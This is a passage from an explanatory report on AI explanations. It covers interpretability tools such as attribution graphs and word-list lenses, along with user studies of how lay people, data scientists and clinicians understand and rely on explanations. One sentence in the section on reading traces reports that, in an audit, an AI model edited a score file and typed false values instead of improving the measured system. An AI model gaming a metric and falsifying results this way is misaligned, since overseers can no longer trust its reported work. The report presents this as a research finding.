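However, much of the computation does not pass through these patterns. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model correctly continued a text with an adjective, but "adjective" appeared on the list only when the researchers asked for the part of speech. A model can thus use a property of the text without having it in a form it could report.

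The model could not describe how it added 36 and 59, perhaps because the network does addition outside the part that the model can report. The experiments described here did not test this explanation. Naming a concept is also a much smaller task than explaining a decision, so a model that reliably names the sport it has picked may still be unable to give the reason for its choice.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single word or word-piece in the model's vocabulary, and that its lists are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the network. The work comes from a company studying its own models, but it has released the code, and *J-Space*, an explainer on the website Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

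### How much of a computation the traces recover

The second network that Ameisen and colleagues train is a stand-in model, with the usual weaknesses of stand-ins. For a small 18-layer language model, their largest stand-in predicted the same next word as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. They left out the easiest prompts, where the original's confidence was above 80 percent, so the figure for ordinary text may be higher.

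To explain a particular prompt, researchers add a correction for every error the stand-in makes, so that its output matches the original model's exactly. The stand-in may still reach that output in a different way. The steep straight line that LIME can fit in the small lender example has the same problem, since it is exact only for the refused applicant and the people most like her. Researchers therefore have to test the graph by changing the original model. Ameisen and colleagues report that such tests generally agree with the graphs, with some deviations.

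The graphs also don't explain how a language model selects which earlier words to draw information from, which it does through a mechanism called attention. The method records the information that arrives from those words but takes the selection as given. If the lender's model drew information from the branch manager's note, the graph could show how that information was used but not why the model had selected the note.

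A complete graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt. Removing the weak ones typically cuts the number of internal features by a factor of ten and loses about 20 percent of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links remain, which researchers simplify further by hand for the diagrams they publish. Lindsey and colleagues say they gain satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases, including the addition example, come from that quarter.

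### Checking the labels

People can read a graph only because somebody has labeled its parts, and those labels can be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues call some of theirs very rough. They fix the labels and groups before measuring the effects of changing the model, so that they cannot adjust a label to fit the result.

Sometimes a case that seems to contradict an internal feature's label turns out to fit it. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in lists of academic references, which contain no explicit addition. The researchers found that it was active where a journal's volume number ended in 6 and the year before its first volume ended in 9. Adding the two gives the year of publication, which therefore ends in 5. When they replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model changed its prediction from 1995 to 1998, as it should if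 the label is right.

Chouman and colleagues tested labels on a larger scale, in a small network that sorts pictures into ten classes. For each pair of classes, they amplified eight units whose strongest association was with the second class and checked whether the network changed its answer to that class. The answer changed in 76.3 percent of trials, compared with 6.7 percent for randomly chosen units. Switching off the eight units for the correct class lowered accuracy by 38.3 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for random units. The labels were less useful for deer, where the gap between chosen and random units was only 4.7 points.

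Labels also depend on the vocabulary researchers start with. When Chouman and colleagues described parts of GPT-2, an early language model, with grammatical terms such as "noun" and "subject", their labels identified only 3 of 16 parts whose roles earlier research had established. When they used terms for what the parts do, such as attending to the previous word, the labels identified 13. But a good description of a part does not show that the part matters for a given answer. In a stricter test on GPT-2, the parts that each type of description picked out contributed no more to the answers than randomly chosen parts.

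### Who can read a trace

A doctor might be able to use some of these traces. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient with pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. Its answer was visual disturbances. The trace showed features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the prompt had not mentioned. When the researchers suppressed those features, the answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits another diagnosis the model had also represented. An obstetrician could recognise both lines of reasoning and judge whether they were sensible.

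This was a textbook case, however. In another case, the model proposed asking a man with swollen ankles about chest pain. This is a good way to tell two heart conditions apart, but the researchers who built the tool could not determine from the graph whether the model had compared the two. A cardiologist who has just learned to use the tool probably could not determine this either.

The word lists from the Jacobian lens also need interpretation, though they look easier to read. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.6 edited a score file instead of improving the system that the score measured. "Realistic" appeared on the list as the model decided on the edit, and "manipulation" appeared as it typed the false values. Anthropic interprets "realistic" as a likely sign that the model intended to make the data look plausible. That reading may be right, but a single word could also have come from something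 else in the text.

An applicant would normally get such findings in plain language, with no trace attached. Chouman and colleagues asked 15 people to rate their system's explanations of internal units on a scale from 1 to 5. One set of explanations concerned a network that generates faces, and the other concerned the picture-sorting network. They also had two language models rate the explanations:

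| Raters | Face network | Picture-sorting network |
|---|---|---|
| beginners | 4.17 | 4.40 |
| intermediate users | 4.11 | 4.00 |
| experts | 3.76 | 3.75 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.25 | 4.27 |
| Claude Opus | 4.60 | 4.52 |

Beginners gave higher ratings than experts for both networks. The gap was widest for the trustworthiness of the explanations of the picture-sorting network, which beginners rated 4.43 and experts 3.60. Beginners also rated faithfulness higher, although they could hardly judge it. Their ratings are better evidence of how plausible the explanations sounded, and people can find even empty explanations persuasive.

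The numbers are weak evidence for the size of the gap. Each network had only nine raters across three levels of expertise, so one strict expert could account for much of it. The raters also hardly agreed. Chouman and colleagues attribute this to experts' consistently stricter standards and note that most ratings of the same item were within one point. But consistently stricter standards would not have lowered agreement about which qualities of the explanations were better or worse, and that agreement was low too. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement), it was 0.26 for the face network and 0.08 for the other.

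Claude Opus gave more generous ratings than the beginners did, which is a reason for lenders to be cautious about automating such checks with language models. A debt adviser who doubts a letter would do better to ask the lender to run the file again without the branch manager's note. This test doesn't require a graph, and if the decision changes, she knows the letter should have mentioned the note.

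## What affected persons understand from an explanation

The refused applicant usually has nothing to check the lender's letter against. She reads it, forms some idea of how the lender decides, and judges whether the refusal was fair. Then she contests the refusal, changes something about her situation, or gives up. She can go wrong at any of these steps without noticing, even if every statement in the letter is true.

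### Testing whether someone has understood

Researchers can ask people whether they understood an explanation, or they can set them a task that requires understanding. *Human-centric Explanation Facilities* (Chromik, 2021) describes a review of 34 publications on such user studies and lists their tasks. In forward simulation, participants predict the system's output for a new case. In counterfactual simulation, they predict how a change in the inputs would affect the output. In other tasks, they have to notice that a system gets its answers for a bad reason, as when a classifier recognised wolves by the snow in the photos.

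An affected person needs similar skills. Suppose the lender sends the applicant her Shapley values (+20 for the income, −25 for the missed payment and −15 for the move, from a starting score of 50). Two questions would show what she has learned from them:

- Would the lender approve her colleague, who has a steady income and has just moved but has never missed a payment? She adds 50 + 20 − 15 = 55 and says no. The lender's formula gives the colleague 70 points and a loan.
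- Would she get the loan without the move on her file? As before, she arrives at 45 points instead of 60 and says no. She will therefore neither dispute a false entry nor wait until a real move is no longer recent.

She read every number correctly but drew conclusions that the numbers don't support. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) proposes pairing an explanation with a second one chosen to prevent the likely misreading. Next to the −15, the lender could print that she would have scored 60 and got the loan if she hadn't moved. A similar line about the missed payment would also lead her to the right answer about her colleague.

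A satisfaction survey would probably miss the problem. Participants rate how much they liked the explanation or how helpful they found it, and the applicant may well like a letter that is polite, short and full of exact figures. Satisfaction is poor evidence that the applicant could answer either question, though it matters to a company that wants people to keep using its product.

### Explanations with nothing in them

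In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues had people ask to jump the queue at a photocopier. When the request was small, others were more likely to agree if the person added that they had to make copies, even though this reason gave no new information. Researchers call this kind of explanation placebic, after the placebo pill. The small lender's version might read: "Our system considered your income, your payments and your address history, and you do not currently meet our criteria." The applicant already knew that she didn't meet the criteria, and she could have guessed what information the system considered.

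Two experiments from the University of Tulsa compared empty explanations with informative ones and with none. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught online workers two chess tactics, forks (one piece attacks two others at once) and pins (a piece cannot safely move because it shields a more valuable one). When participants chose a wrong move in practice, a program recommended the right one. One group saw only the recommendation. The second group also read an empty explanation, such as "this move is the most advantageous", and the third read an informative one, such as that the move attacked the king and a rook with a pawn. Everyone then tried up to five test puzzles without help.

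Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, used the same three conditions with 189 people, 63 in each group, who chose the age at which imaginary Americans should start drawing their Social Security pension. Someone who waits gets higher monthly payments but for fewer years, and marriage complicates the choice. After each of ten practice cases, all three groups saw the best ages. One group also read an empty explanation, such as that filing at 70 would bring this person the most in the long run. Another read an informative one, such as that this person would live a long time and should therefore file late to increase the monthly payments. All three groups then did ten test cases without explanations.

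| Group | Chess score, practice (higher is better) | Chess score, test | Pension error in years, practice (lower is better) | Pension error in years, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no explanation | 0.119 | 0.110 | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| empty explanation | 0.130 | 0.102 | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| informative explanation | 0.126 | 0.129 | 2.95 | 2.52 |

The chess score combines the number of moves with the time taken. A score of 0.129 means solving a puzzle in the two necessary moves within 30 seconds, and 0.102 means taking 48 seconds. In both tests, people who had read informative explanations did significantly better than people who had read empty ones. The difference between informative explanations and no explanation was not significant for chess. In the pension study, it was significant for the bonus money participants earned but not for their average error.

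The benefit was also modest. Informative explanations reduced the average pension error by about four months compared with no explanation, to two and a half years. The chess study excluded 163 of its 371 test attempts because the participant had not finished, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. This removed many of the worst performances, so the scores describe only people who coped reasonably well.

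None of the chess ratings differed significantly between the groups, so someone who saw only the survey would have concluded that the three conditions were equally good. In the pension study, people were as satisfied with a program that gave empty explanations as with one that gave informative ones, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Shymanski and colleagues emphasise this result, but it holds for only one of their three ratings, which was based on statements such as "I enjoyed the AI agent". For the ratings of how well the practice had prepared people and how much the explanations had helped, the data were not enough to establish either a difference or equality.

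Those two ratings had correlations of −0.39 and −0.32 with test error, so people who did well tended to rate the practice and the explanations more highly. But participants filled in the survey after the test, which had shown them their error and bonus for every case, so they may have been rating how well they had done. A loan applicant gets no such feedback, so her opinion of the letter is probably a less reliable sign of how well she understood it.

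Empty explanations did not make people happier than no explanation in either study. The chess paper's summary nevertheless states that most explanations increase satisfaction whatever their quality. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred each time one appeared. An earlier, small study by Malin Eiband and others found that empty explanations raised trust in a nutrition app about as much as real ones did. Empty explanations can therefore improve people's opinion of a system in some settings, but a company cannot rely on this effect.

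The researchers wrote all these explanations by hand, aiming to teach a skill. The applicant doesn't want to learn how to assess loans. She has only her own case and cannot practise on ten others first.

### Feeling that one understands

Most people think they know how a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. In their experiments, people rated their knowledge of devices and natural phenomena, wrote an explanation, and then rated their knowledge lower. The effect is weaker for facts, such as the names of capitals, and for procedures, such as baking, presumably because people can more easily tell whether they know those.

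Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who read Shapley values. Forty participants in supervised sessions and 107 online workers took the role of private lenders on a lending website. A model made of 100 decision trees had estimated each borrower's risk of default from seven facts. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, in which the shading of each cell showed how much one fact had raised or lowered the estimate. They rated their understanding of the system several times, between tasks in which they explained its behaviour in their own words or predicted what it would do.

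In both groups, participants' average rating of their own understanding fell as the tests went on. This could partly reflect discouragement after a series of hard questions. A second result is harder to attribute to discouragement. According to Chromik, participants who relied on quick impressions spent significantly less time on the table than more analytical participants and understood the system less well when tested, yet they rated their understanding higher and were more confident in their predictions.

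Chromik and colleagues suggest that one cause is that people mistake knowing the names of the parts for knowing how they work together. The refused applicant knows that the lender uses her income, payments and moves, and she has a number for each, which feels like knowing the rule. But if a friend asked her what happens to people who move but always pay on time, she might realise she had no idea.

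Some people are harder to reassure. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people assessed loan applications with the help of different kinds of explanation. Twelve participants called rule-based explanations useful and easy to understand, and 11 said similar things about examples. But one found the explanation very helpful but still hard to trust, because they didn't know the mechanism behind it. A lender could easily encourage this caution by including a question in the letter, such as whether the reader thinks she would have got the loan without the move, and printing the answer on the back.

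### Fairness and the decision to contest

An applicant who understands a decision may still find it unjust. In *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments to test whether the style of an explanation affects how just people consider automated decisions about matters such as loans and insurance. Style made a difference mainly when participants saw several styles and could compare them. When each participant saw only one, differences between the situations obscured any effect of the explanation. Participants commented on arbitrary rules, being judged by generalisations, and dignity.

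The second result is more relevant to a real applicant, who normally gets one letter in one style. A lender that switches from attributions to counterfactuals to make its refusals seem fairer will probably be disappointed. Judging by the comments, one reason is that a clearer explanation will not help much if the applicant objects to being judged by what other borrowers did.

Who people think wrote an explanation may matter more than its style. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and others in which empty explanations made people think human moderators of online comments were less biased, but did not have this effect for AI moderators. In another, by Bingjie Liu, empty explanations increased trust only when participants thought they came from a person. If this carries over to lending, the refused applicant would find the empty letter more soothing with a loan officer's signature,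 although she would learn no more from it.

Whether a decision seems fair is also a poor guide to whether it is worth contesting. Suppose the lender refuses an applicant who missed a payment, but would have given her the loan if it had not wrongly recorded that she had moved. Its letter mentions only the missed payment. That reason sounds fair to her, so she lets the matter rest. A letter that mentioned the move would strike her as odd and perhaps unjust, but she would know at once that the lender had made a mistake.

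Lenders have little incentive to send the second letter. Chromik warns that companies may design explanations for purposes other than understanding, and borrows the term "dark patterns" from research on websites that trick their users. One such pattern is obstruction, or making an explanation so hard to get that people stop asking. Another is overload. In a mock-up, an explanation that could be entirely accurate runs to seven pages, starts with the fact that the company uses a "naive Bayes classifier", and has a single button marked OK.

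### Words, charts and speech

Most feature-attribution software produces charts, which may not suit people outside the field. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tested explanations of a tool that estimates a person's risk of cancer. People seemed to prefer text to charts, but the researchers found no evidence that any type of explanation led to better comprehension when they tested it. Here too, a designer would draw different conclusions from ratings than from test results. If the two formats are equally clear, a clinic may as well use the one that patients like.

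Simple charts can be as good as elaborate ones. In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues compared three ways to draw SHAP values in a study with 546 participants. Plain bar charts did as well as waterfall charts, in which each bar starts where the last one ended to show how the contributions add up. Force plots, which place all the contributions along one line, seemed to do worse. A waterfall chart might even mislead the refused applicant. Seeing that the bars add up to 30, she might subtract the bar for the move and get the wrong answer.

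A blind applicant who uses a screen reader gets nothing from a chart without a text description, and a colour-blind applicant may be unable to tell red bars from green ones. The *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines* of the World Wide Web Consortium (2023) therefore require a text alternative for pictures and forbid conveying information by colour alone. The table with shaded cells that Chromik and colleagues used would need a written version to meet this standard. Writing one is easy for the small lender, since two sentences cover the whole decision. A saliency map of an x-ray is much harder to put into words, because it shows where the network responded but not what was there.

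Speech may work for sighted people as well. In a thesis at Delft University of Technology, Robbemond had people use a decision-support system to judge whether statements were credible. They were more accurate with explanations than without, and explanations in text or audio, with or without graphics, worked better than graphics alone. A lender could read the letter to the applicant over the telephone, which would also help people who read with difficulty.

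### Asking questions back

The applicant could also ask questions on the telephone. Chromik thinks one fixed explanation is unlikely to answer everything a person wants to know. He recommends letting people ask follow-up questions, as users of older expert systems such as MYCIN could. He also recommends that the system ask people what they believe before it explains anything. If the applicant says she thinks she was refused the loan because of the missed payment, the system can tell her that this is half of the reason and then explain how her move contributed, whereas a printed letter has to be written without asking her what she believes.

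People as well as programs can explain a system's decisions. *On Two XAI Cultures* (2021) reports on a company in a highly regulated industry where the AI experts themselves explained the system's decisions, in non-technical terms, to colleagues and other stakeholders without technical training. Such an expert can tell from a question that the listener has misunderstood something. Few lenders will have a data scientist speak to every refused applicant, but a loan officer with the formula and a short briefing could answer most of an applicant's questions.

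A chatbot would be cheaper, but conversation can also strengthen the illusion of understanding. Earlier experiments found that people who search the internet for explanations overrate their own ability to explain. *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI* (Aslanov, 2025), a conference poster, presented evidence that talking to ChatGPT makes the illusion larger. The poster concerned explanations in general, and its participants had not been refused anything. Still, it is a reason to test chatbots that explain decisions by measuring what users can do afterwards, since users may feel very well informed without understanding the decision.

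### Where explanations helped

In the studies that found a benefit, the explanation usually gave people information they could apply directly to the next question. For example, the pension sentences were about long and short lives, and the next case again listed how long each person would live. The counterfactuals in the drink-driving experiment, which also brought a small gain, mentioned facts that appeared again in every new case.

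*Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (2023) also reports that explanations helped. They showed what change in the inputs would raise or lower a model's confidence in its prediction. People who received them understood the model better and trusted it more than people who did not. Explanations presented as examples worked about as well as those presented as graphs.

Anyone who writes such explanations can learn from the mistakes that remained. Some participants picked the case in which the model was least confident when asked for the one in which it was most confident. Others assumed that confidence rose or fell steadily with a feature whose values were unordered categories. The refused applicant could easily make a similar mistake with her letter. If she reads that a recent move counted against her, she may assume that older moves count a little less and that two moves count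 double. The lender's formula makes no such distinctions, so the letter should state when a move stops being recent and that it will not count against her from that day.

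## What expert users do with an explanation

A loan officer who opens the refused applicant's file may see the same Shapley values as in the applicant's letter, including the −15 for the move. She has to decide whether to follow the system or overrule it. After years in lending, she knows what a good reason for a refusal looks like. She has chased borrowers who fell behind and then moved, so the −15 makes sense to her straight away. But her experience with borrowers hasn't taught her how the formula works, so she may misread the −15 as the applicant did.

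The lender's data scientist would not misread the −15, but he may not know that the branches tick "recent move" for anyone who changes a postal address, including people who have only rented a mailbox. If the two never talk, neither will notice that the deduction is being applied to people who haven't moved.

### Data scientists and the people aged 38

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether two popular tools help data scientists find faults in a model. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about the problems they meet at work. The researchers then planted those problems in American census data from 1994 and trained models to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, because programmers often fill in missing values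 this way. The models learned that people aged exactly 38 were unusually likely to earn more than $50,000.

Eleven data scientists explored the result. Six used an additive model, whose curves they could look at directly, and five used SHAP charts of a more complex model. All had a printed tutorial.

| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it |
|---|---|
| the model learned from 1994 data and may not work today | 10 of 11 |
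| explanations of 20 wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| missing ages filled in as 38 | 4 of 11 |
| two features with the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| working hours divided into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| one type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |

These counts are generous, since any sign of confusion or suspicion earned credit. Participants still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike at 38, admitted not knowing why it was there, and decided that it made sense because the chart showed it so clearly. Another ran a statistical test on the data, found the same pattern and concluded, "All's good!", although the test had confirmed only that the model matched the incorrect data.

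Two participants, by contrast, made little use of the tool, one of them after failing to work out how SHAP calculated its scores. Kaur and colleagues classify this as underuse. It seems a healthier reaction than assuming, as another participant did, that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

A survey of 197 people with experience in machine learning then tested how closely they looked at the charts. About half saw genuine charts, and the others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. People with the rearranged charts had less confidence in the model, but they were just as confident that the explanations were reasonable and no more likely to voice suspicions. One of them explained that a college education, a full-time private job, a civilian spouse and white race together pointed to a high income,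 "which makes actual sense". Across the whole survey, about two-thirds rated the model as more ready for use than not.

Many participants had misread the charts at a more basic level. Each chart had an axis for the score that a feature contributed. When Kaur and colleagues asked what this score meant in the chart for a single prediction, 5.6 percent described it accurately, 16.4 percent gave a partly accurate description, 23.4 percent repeated the axis title, and 54.6 percent did not understand it at all. Participants often mistook the score for the model's prediction or the person's actual income group. For the two other kinds of chart, only 1.9 percent gave an accurate description.

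Experience helped a little. People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts better and were less willing to put the model into use. But the correlation between experience and confidence in the model was only −0.27, and individuals varied widely. One participant with two months of experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years saw no warning signs in a rearranged chart. The additive model's curves were easier to read than the SHAP charts, although the two tools also differed in design and described different models.

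*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) recommends tutorials even for experienced users. The ten practitioners it studied mostly managed to answer questions with a new tool but struggled with background concepts, such as how common each outcome is before anyone looks at the case. However, Kaur's participants had tutorials and still misread the charts. The trouble may begin before the tutorial, because people with a background in machine learning bring expectations about what they will learn from an explanation. According to *Sensible AI* (2022), these expectations can lead them to use it too much or too little.

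### Numbers that look like reasons

One such expectation is that numbers mean something useful. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 students from a university AI course with 83 online workers who knew nothing about AI or programming. Both groups watched videos of three robots that had to cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves and differed only in their explanations. One gave reasons in sentences, the second only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the third displayed a row of unlabeled numbers.

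The numbers were Q-values, the program's estimates of how much future reward each possible move would bring. The program picks the move with the highest value, so in one sense this was the most faithful of the three explanations. But Q-values contain no information about why one move is better than another, and viewers did not know which number belonged to which move.

The robot that gave reasons did best overall. The students found the robot with the numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but ranked it as more intelligent. Some wrote that the numbers would help them debug the robot if they knew what the numbers meant. Online workers without any AI background could also be impressed, but for a different reason, as one wrote: "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

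Ehsan and colleagues conclude that people with an AI background are more inclined to over-trust numbers. This fits three of their five measures, including confidence in the robot and willingness to give it a second chance after a failure. It fits the intelligence measure less well, because the students and the online workers did not differ significantly in how intelligent they considered the robot with the numbers. The students did, however, rank the robot that announced its moves lower than the online workers did. The students were also undergraduates watching videos, so a professional who has to repair a real robot might discover the limits of unlabelled numbers fairly quickly.

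A row of Shapley values could impress both the small lender's data scientist and its loan officer, regardless of what the values mean.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Unlike the robots' audience, doctors can check for themselves by looking at the patient or the x-ray. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help them notice that a model is biased. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read nine short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause in each case was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

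The clinicians saw two cases without an AI prediction, to measure how well they did alone. They also saw six predictions, some from a standard model and some from a model with a systematic bias, meaning that it repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 226 clinicians saw the predictions with image-based explanations and 231 saw them without explanations.

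Clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their own baseline with the standard model and its explanations. With the biased model, it fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not correct this, according to Patient Safety Learning's (2023) summary of the results. The 4.4-point gain came from the predictions and explanations together, so it cannot be attributed to the explanations alone.

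The failure with the biased model is the more important result, because lawmakers and hospitals often ask for explanations to guard against this kind of fault. An explanation of one x-ray shows what the model used for that patient. To recognise a bias, a doctor would also have to notice that the model should not have used it, during a diagnosis that may well look reasonable.

### A box or a comparison picture

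The kind of explanation also matters. In a 2022 online experiment, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest specialists in internal or emergency medicine, looked at eight chest x-rays. After viewing each one, they saw advice that they believed came from an AI tool about as accurate as experts. The advice was wrong for two of the eight. In half of the experiment's conditions, the advice came with a local explanation, a box drawn around the part of the x-ray that supposedly led to the diagnosis. In the other half, it came with a global explanation, a typical x-ray of the suggested disease for comparison.

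| | Box on the x-ray | Comparison picture |
|---|---|---|
| correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| seconds spent on right advice | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| seconds spent on wrong advice | 19.6 | 23.5 |

Boxes clearly helped when the advice was right, but the small difference when it was wrong could easily be chance. With advice that is right three times in four, overall accuracy works out to about 75 percent with boxes and 70 percent with comparison pictures, so a hospital choosing between the two would prefer the boxes.

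The doctors who saw boxes also agreed with the tool faster, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this simple trust, meaning reliance on advice without checking it. The doctors seem to have been unaware of it, since the type of explanation did not significantly affect how useful they found the advice or how confident they felt in their diagnoses.

The tool's stated confidence affected specialists and non-specialists differently. When the advice was right, the internal and emergency physicians did better with boxes than with comparison pictures only if the stated confidence was high, while the radiologists did so only if it was low. Perhaps high stated confidence persuaded the non-specialists, while the radiologists were especially sceptical of advice given with low confidence and only a comparison picture.

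Every physician who read these x-rays received advice with an explanation. The table therefore compares the two types, but it doesn't show how many doctors would have made the same mistakes unaided. Three radiologists drew the boxes and picked the comparison pictures by hand to imitate a good system. There was no model whose workings the explanations could misrepresent, and real saliency maps are often much messier than hand-drawn boxes.

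### What an explanation adds to a prediction

Researchers have to compare the same advice with and without an explanation to find out whether the explanation itself helps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time alone, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent when they also saw a SmoothGrad saliency map. With the prediction, each surgeon read a little over one more scan correctly on average. Adding the map increased this by a fifth of a scan, which was not statistically significant.

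Dermatologists got slightly more out of explanations in medical terms. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), Chanda and colleagues had 76 dermatologists judge 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for the two kinds of image, was 2.8 percentage points higher with a system that explained its diagnoses than with a standard one, or about one more correctly judged image for every two doctors. Because the saliency-map studies used different tasks, this does not prove that medical terms work better than saliency maps, but it would be sensible to test both on the same images.

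An earlier study by the same group, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), examined when doctors trust such a system. As *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* reports, explanations raised trust and confidence among 116 clinicians. The researchers also measured how far the system's reasons overlapped with each doctor's own, with the formula

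overlap = 2 × shared reasons / (doctor's reasons + system's reasons)

If a doctor names three features of a mole and the system names two, with one in common, the overlap is 2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.4. When doctor and system agreed on the diagnosis, trust rose with overlap, but only weakly (correlation 0.087). Doctors do not seem to trust a system simply because it names the same features they do, or at least this measure does not capture it.

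Trust is a doubtful goal. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (2024) reviews seven studies of medical imaging. Four linked explanations to higher trust, two found little or no effect, and one was unclear. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (2025) describes a psychiatric program that doctors felt comfortable with because its recommendations "never surprised" them and came with reasons. Such a program may be reliable, or it may only repeat what the doctor already thinks.

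Experiments on explanations also need to include wrong advice. If all the advice is correct, any explanation that makes people accept more of it will look helpful. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), doctors who were not radiologists benefited from marks on the x-ray, but every piece of advice was correct. The advice was also always correct in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), which warns that wrong advice might impair performance.

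Explanations matter more with conversational AI because language models can explain every suggestion fluently. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (2026), a study of conversational AI in diagnosis, notes that trust drops quickly after an error and is difficult to restore, and that well-designed explanations may partly make up for insufficient reliability. This benefits the system's seller, but it endangers patients if doctors go on trusting an unreliable system because it gives good explanations.

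### Accepting more answers, right and wrong

Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations help people work with an AI that is about as accurate as they are. In experiments on three datasets, people and the AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

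When an expert and a system are equally accurate, explanations that persuade her to accept its answers regardless of whether they are right don't improve her accuracy on average. Suppose a loan officer and a system each get 80 of 100 applications right, and they disagree about 20. Each decision is yes or no, so exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, and since they are equally accurate, each is right ten times. If explanations persuade the officer to switch to the system's answer in eight of the 20 cases, regardless of who is right, she corrects about four mistakes and makes about four new ones.

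Now suppose the system gets 90 cases right and still disagrees with the officer about 20. The system is right in 15 of those cases and the officer in five. The same eight switches now correct about six mistakes and add two, so the officer's total rises to 84. In an experiment with this system, explanations would appear to help, although the officer would have reached 90 by accepting every answer without reading any explanations. Bansal and colleagues point out that earlier studies found improvements from explanations only when the AI alone outperformed both the person and the team.

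Explanations can therefore raise accuracy for a reason unrelated to understanding. To find out which reason applies, researchers need to know what the expert thought before she saw the advice. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025) provides this information by using a before-and-after design, with 50 American physicians and a patient with chest pain. The chest x-ray experiment did not record a diagnosis before the advice appeared, so its results cannot distinguish a doctor who was already wrong from one whom the tool misled.

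### Testing the model or checking the answer

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that validation matters more than explanations of single cases. Validation means testing the model on many patients, preferably including some from other hospitals. Other researchers hold that an explanation is worth having when it lets the expert check an answer with less effort than working out the case herself.

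The experiment with the biased model supports validating models before doctors use them. A doctor who sees one prediction at a time is unlikely to spot a pattern of errors, but a hospital can find it by comparing the model's mistakes across groups of patients. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour draws a more hopeful conclusion and calls for better tools that explain a model's decisions in a way clinicians can understand. Her own results are a reason to validate models without waiting for those tools.

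Validation can also miss faults. Both census models that Kaur and colleagues used were right about 90 percent of the time on test data, but that data would have contained the same false ages as the training data, so a good result could not reveal the problem. A test on people whose real ages were known would have revealed it, which is why Ghassemi and colleagues ask for data from elsewhere. The spike was also visible in the charts, and the four data scientists who questioned it used an explanation to help find the fault.

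A doctor also cannot learn from a validation report which patients the tool is wrong about. The physicians in the chest x-ray experiment believed the tool was about as accurate as experts, which is what they would have concluded from a favourable report. When the tool was wrong, about three-quarters of their diagnoses were wrong too.

The boxes did not appear to help doctors catch the tool's errors in those cases, even though the doctors only had to look at the marked spot. One x-ray was normal, but the tool sometimes reported pneumonia. Of the 28 doctors who saw this false report with a box, six reached the right diagnosis, compared with 11 of the 28 who saw it with a comparison picture. These numbers are too small to show that the boxes did harm. Another patient had a hiatus hernia, where part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, and the tool sometimes called the x-ray normal. A box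 cannot mark something the tool has overlooked, and about a fifth of doctors got this case right with either explanation.

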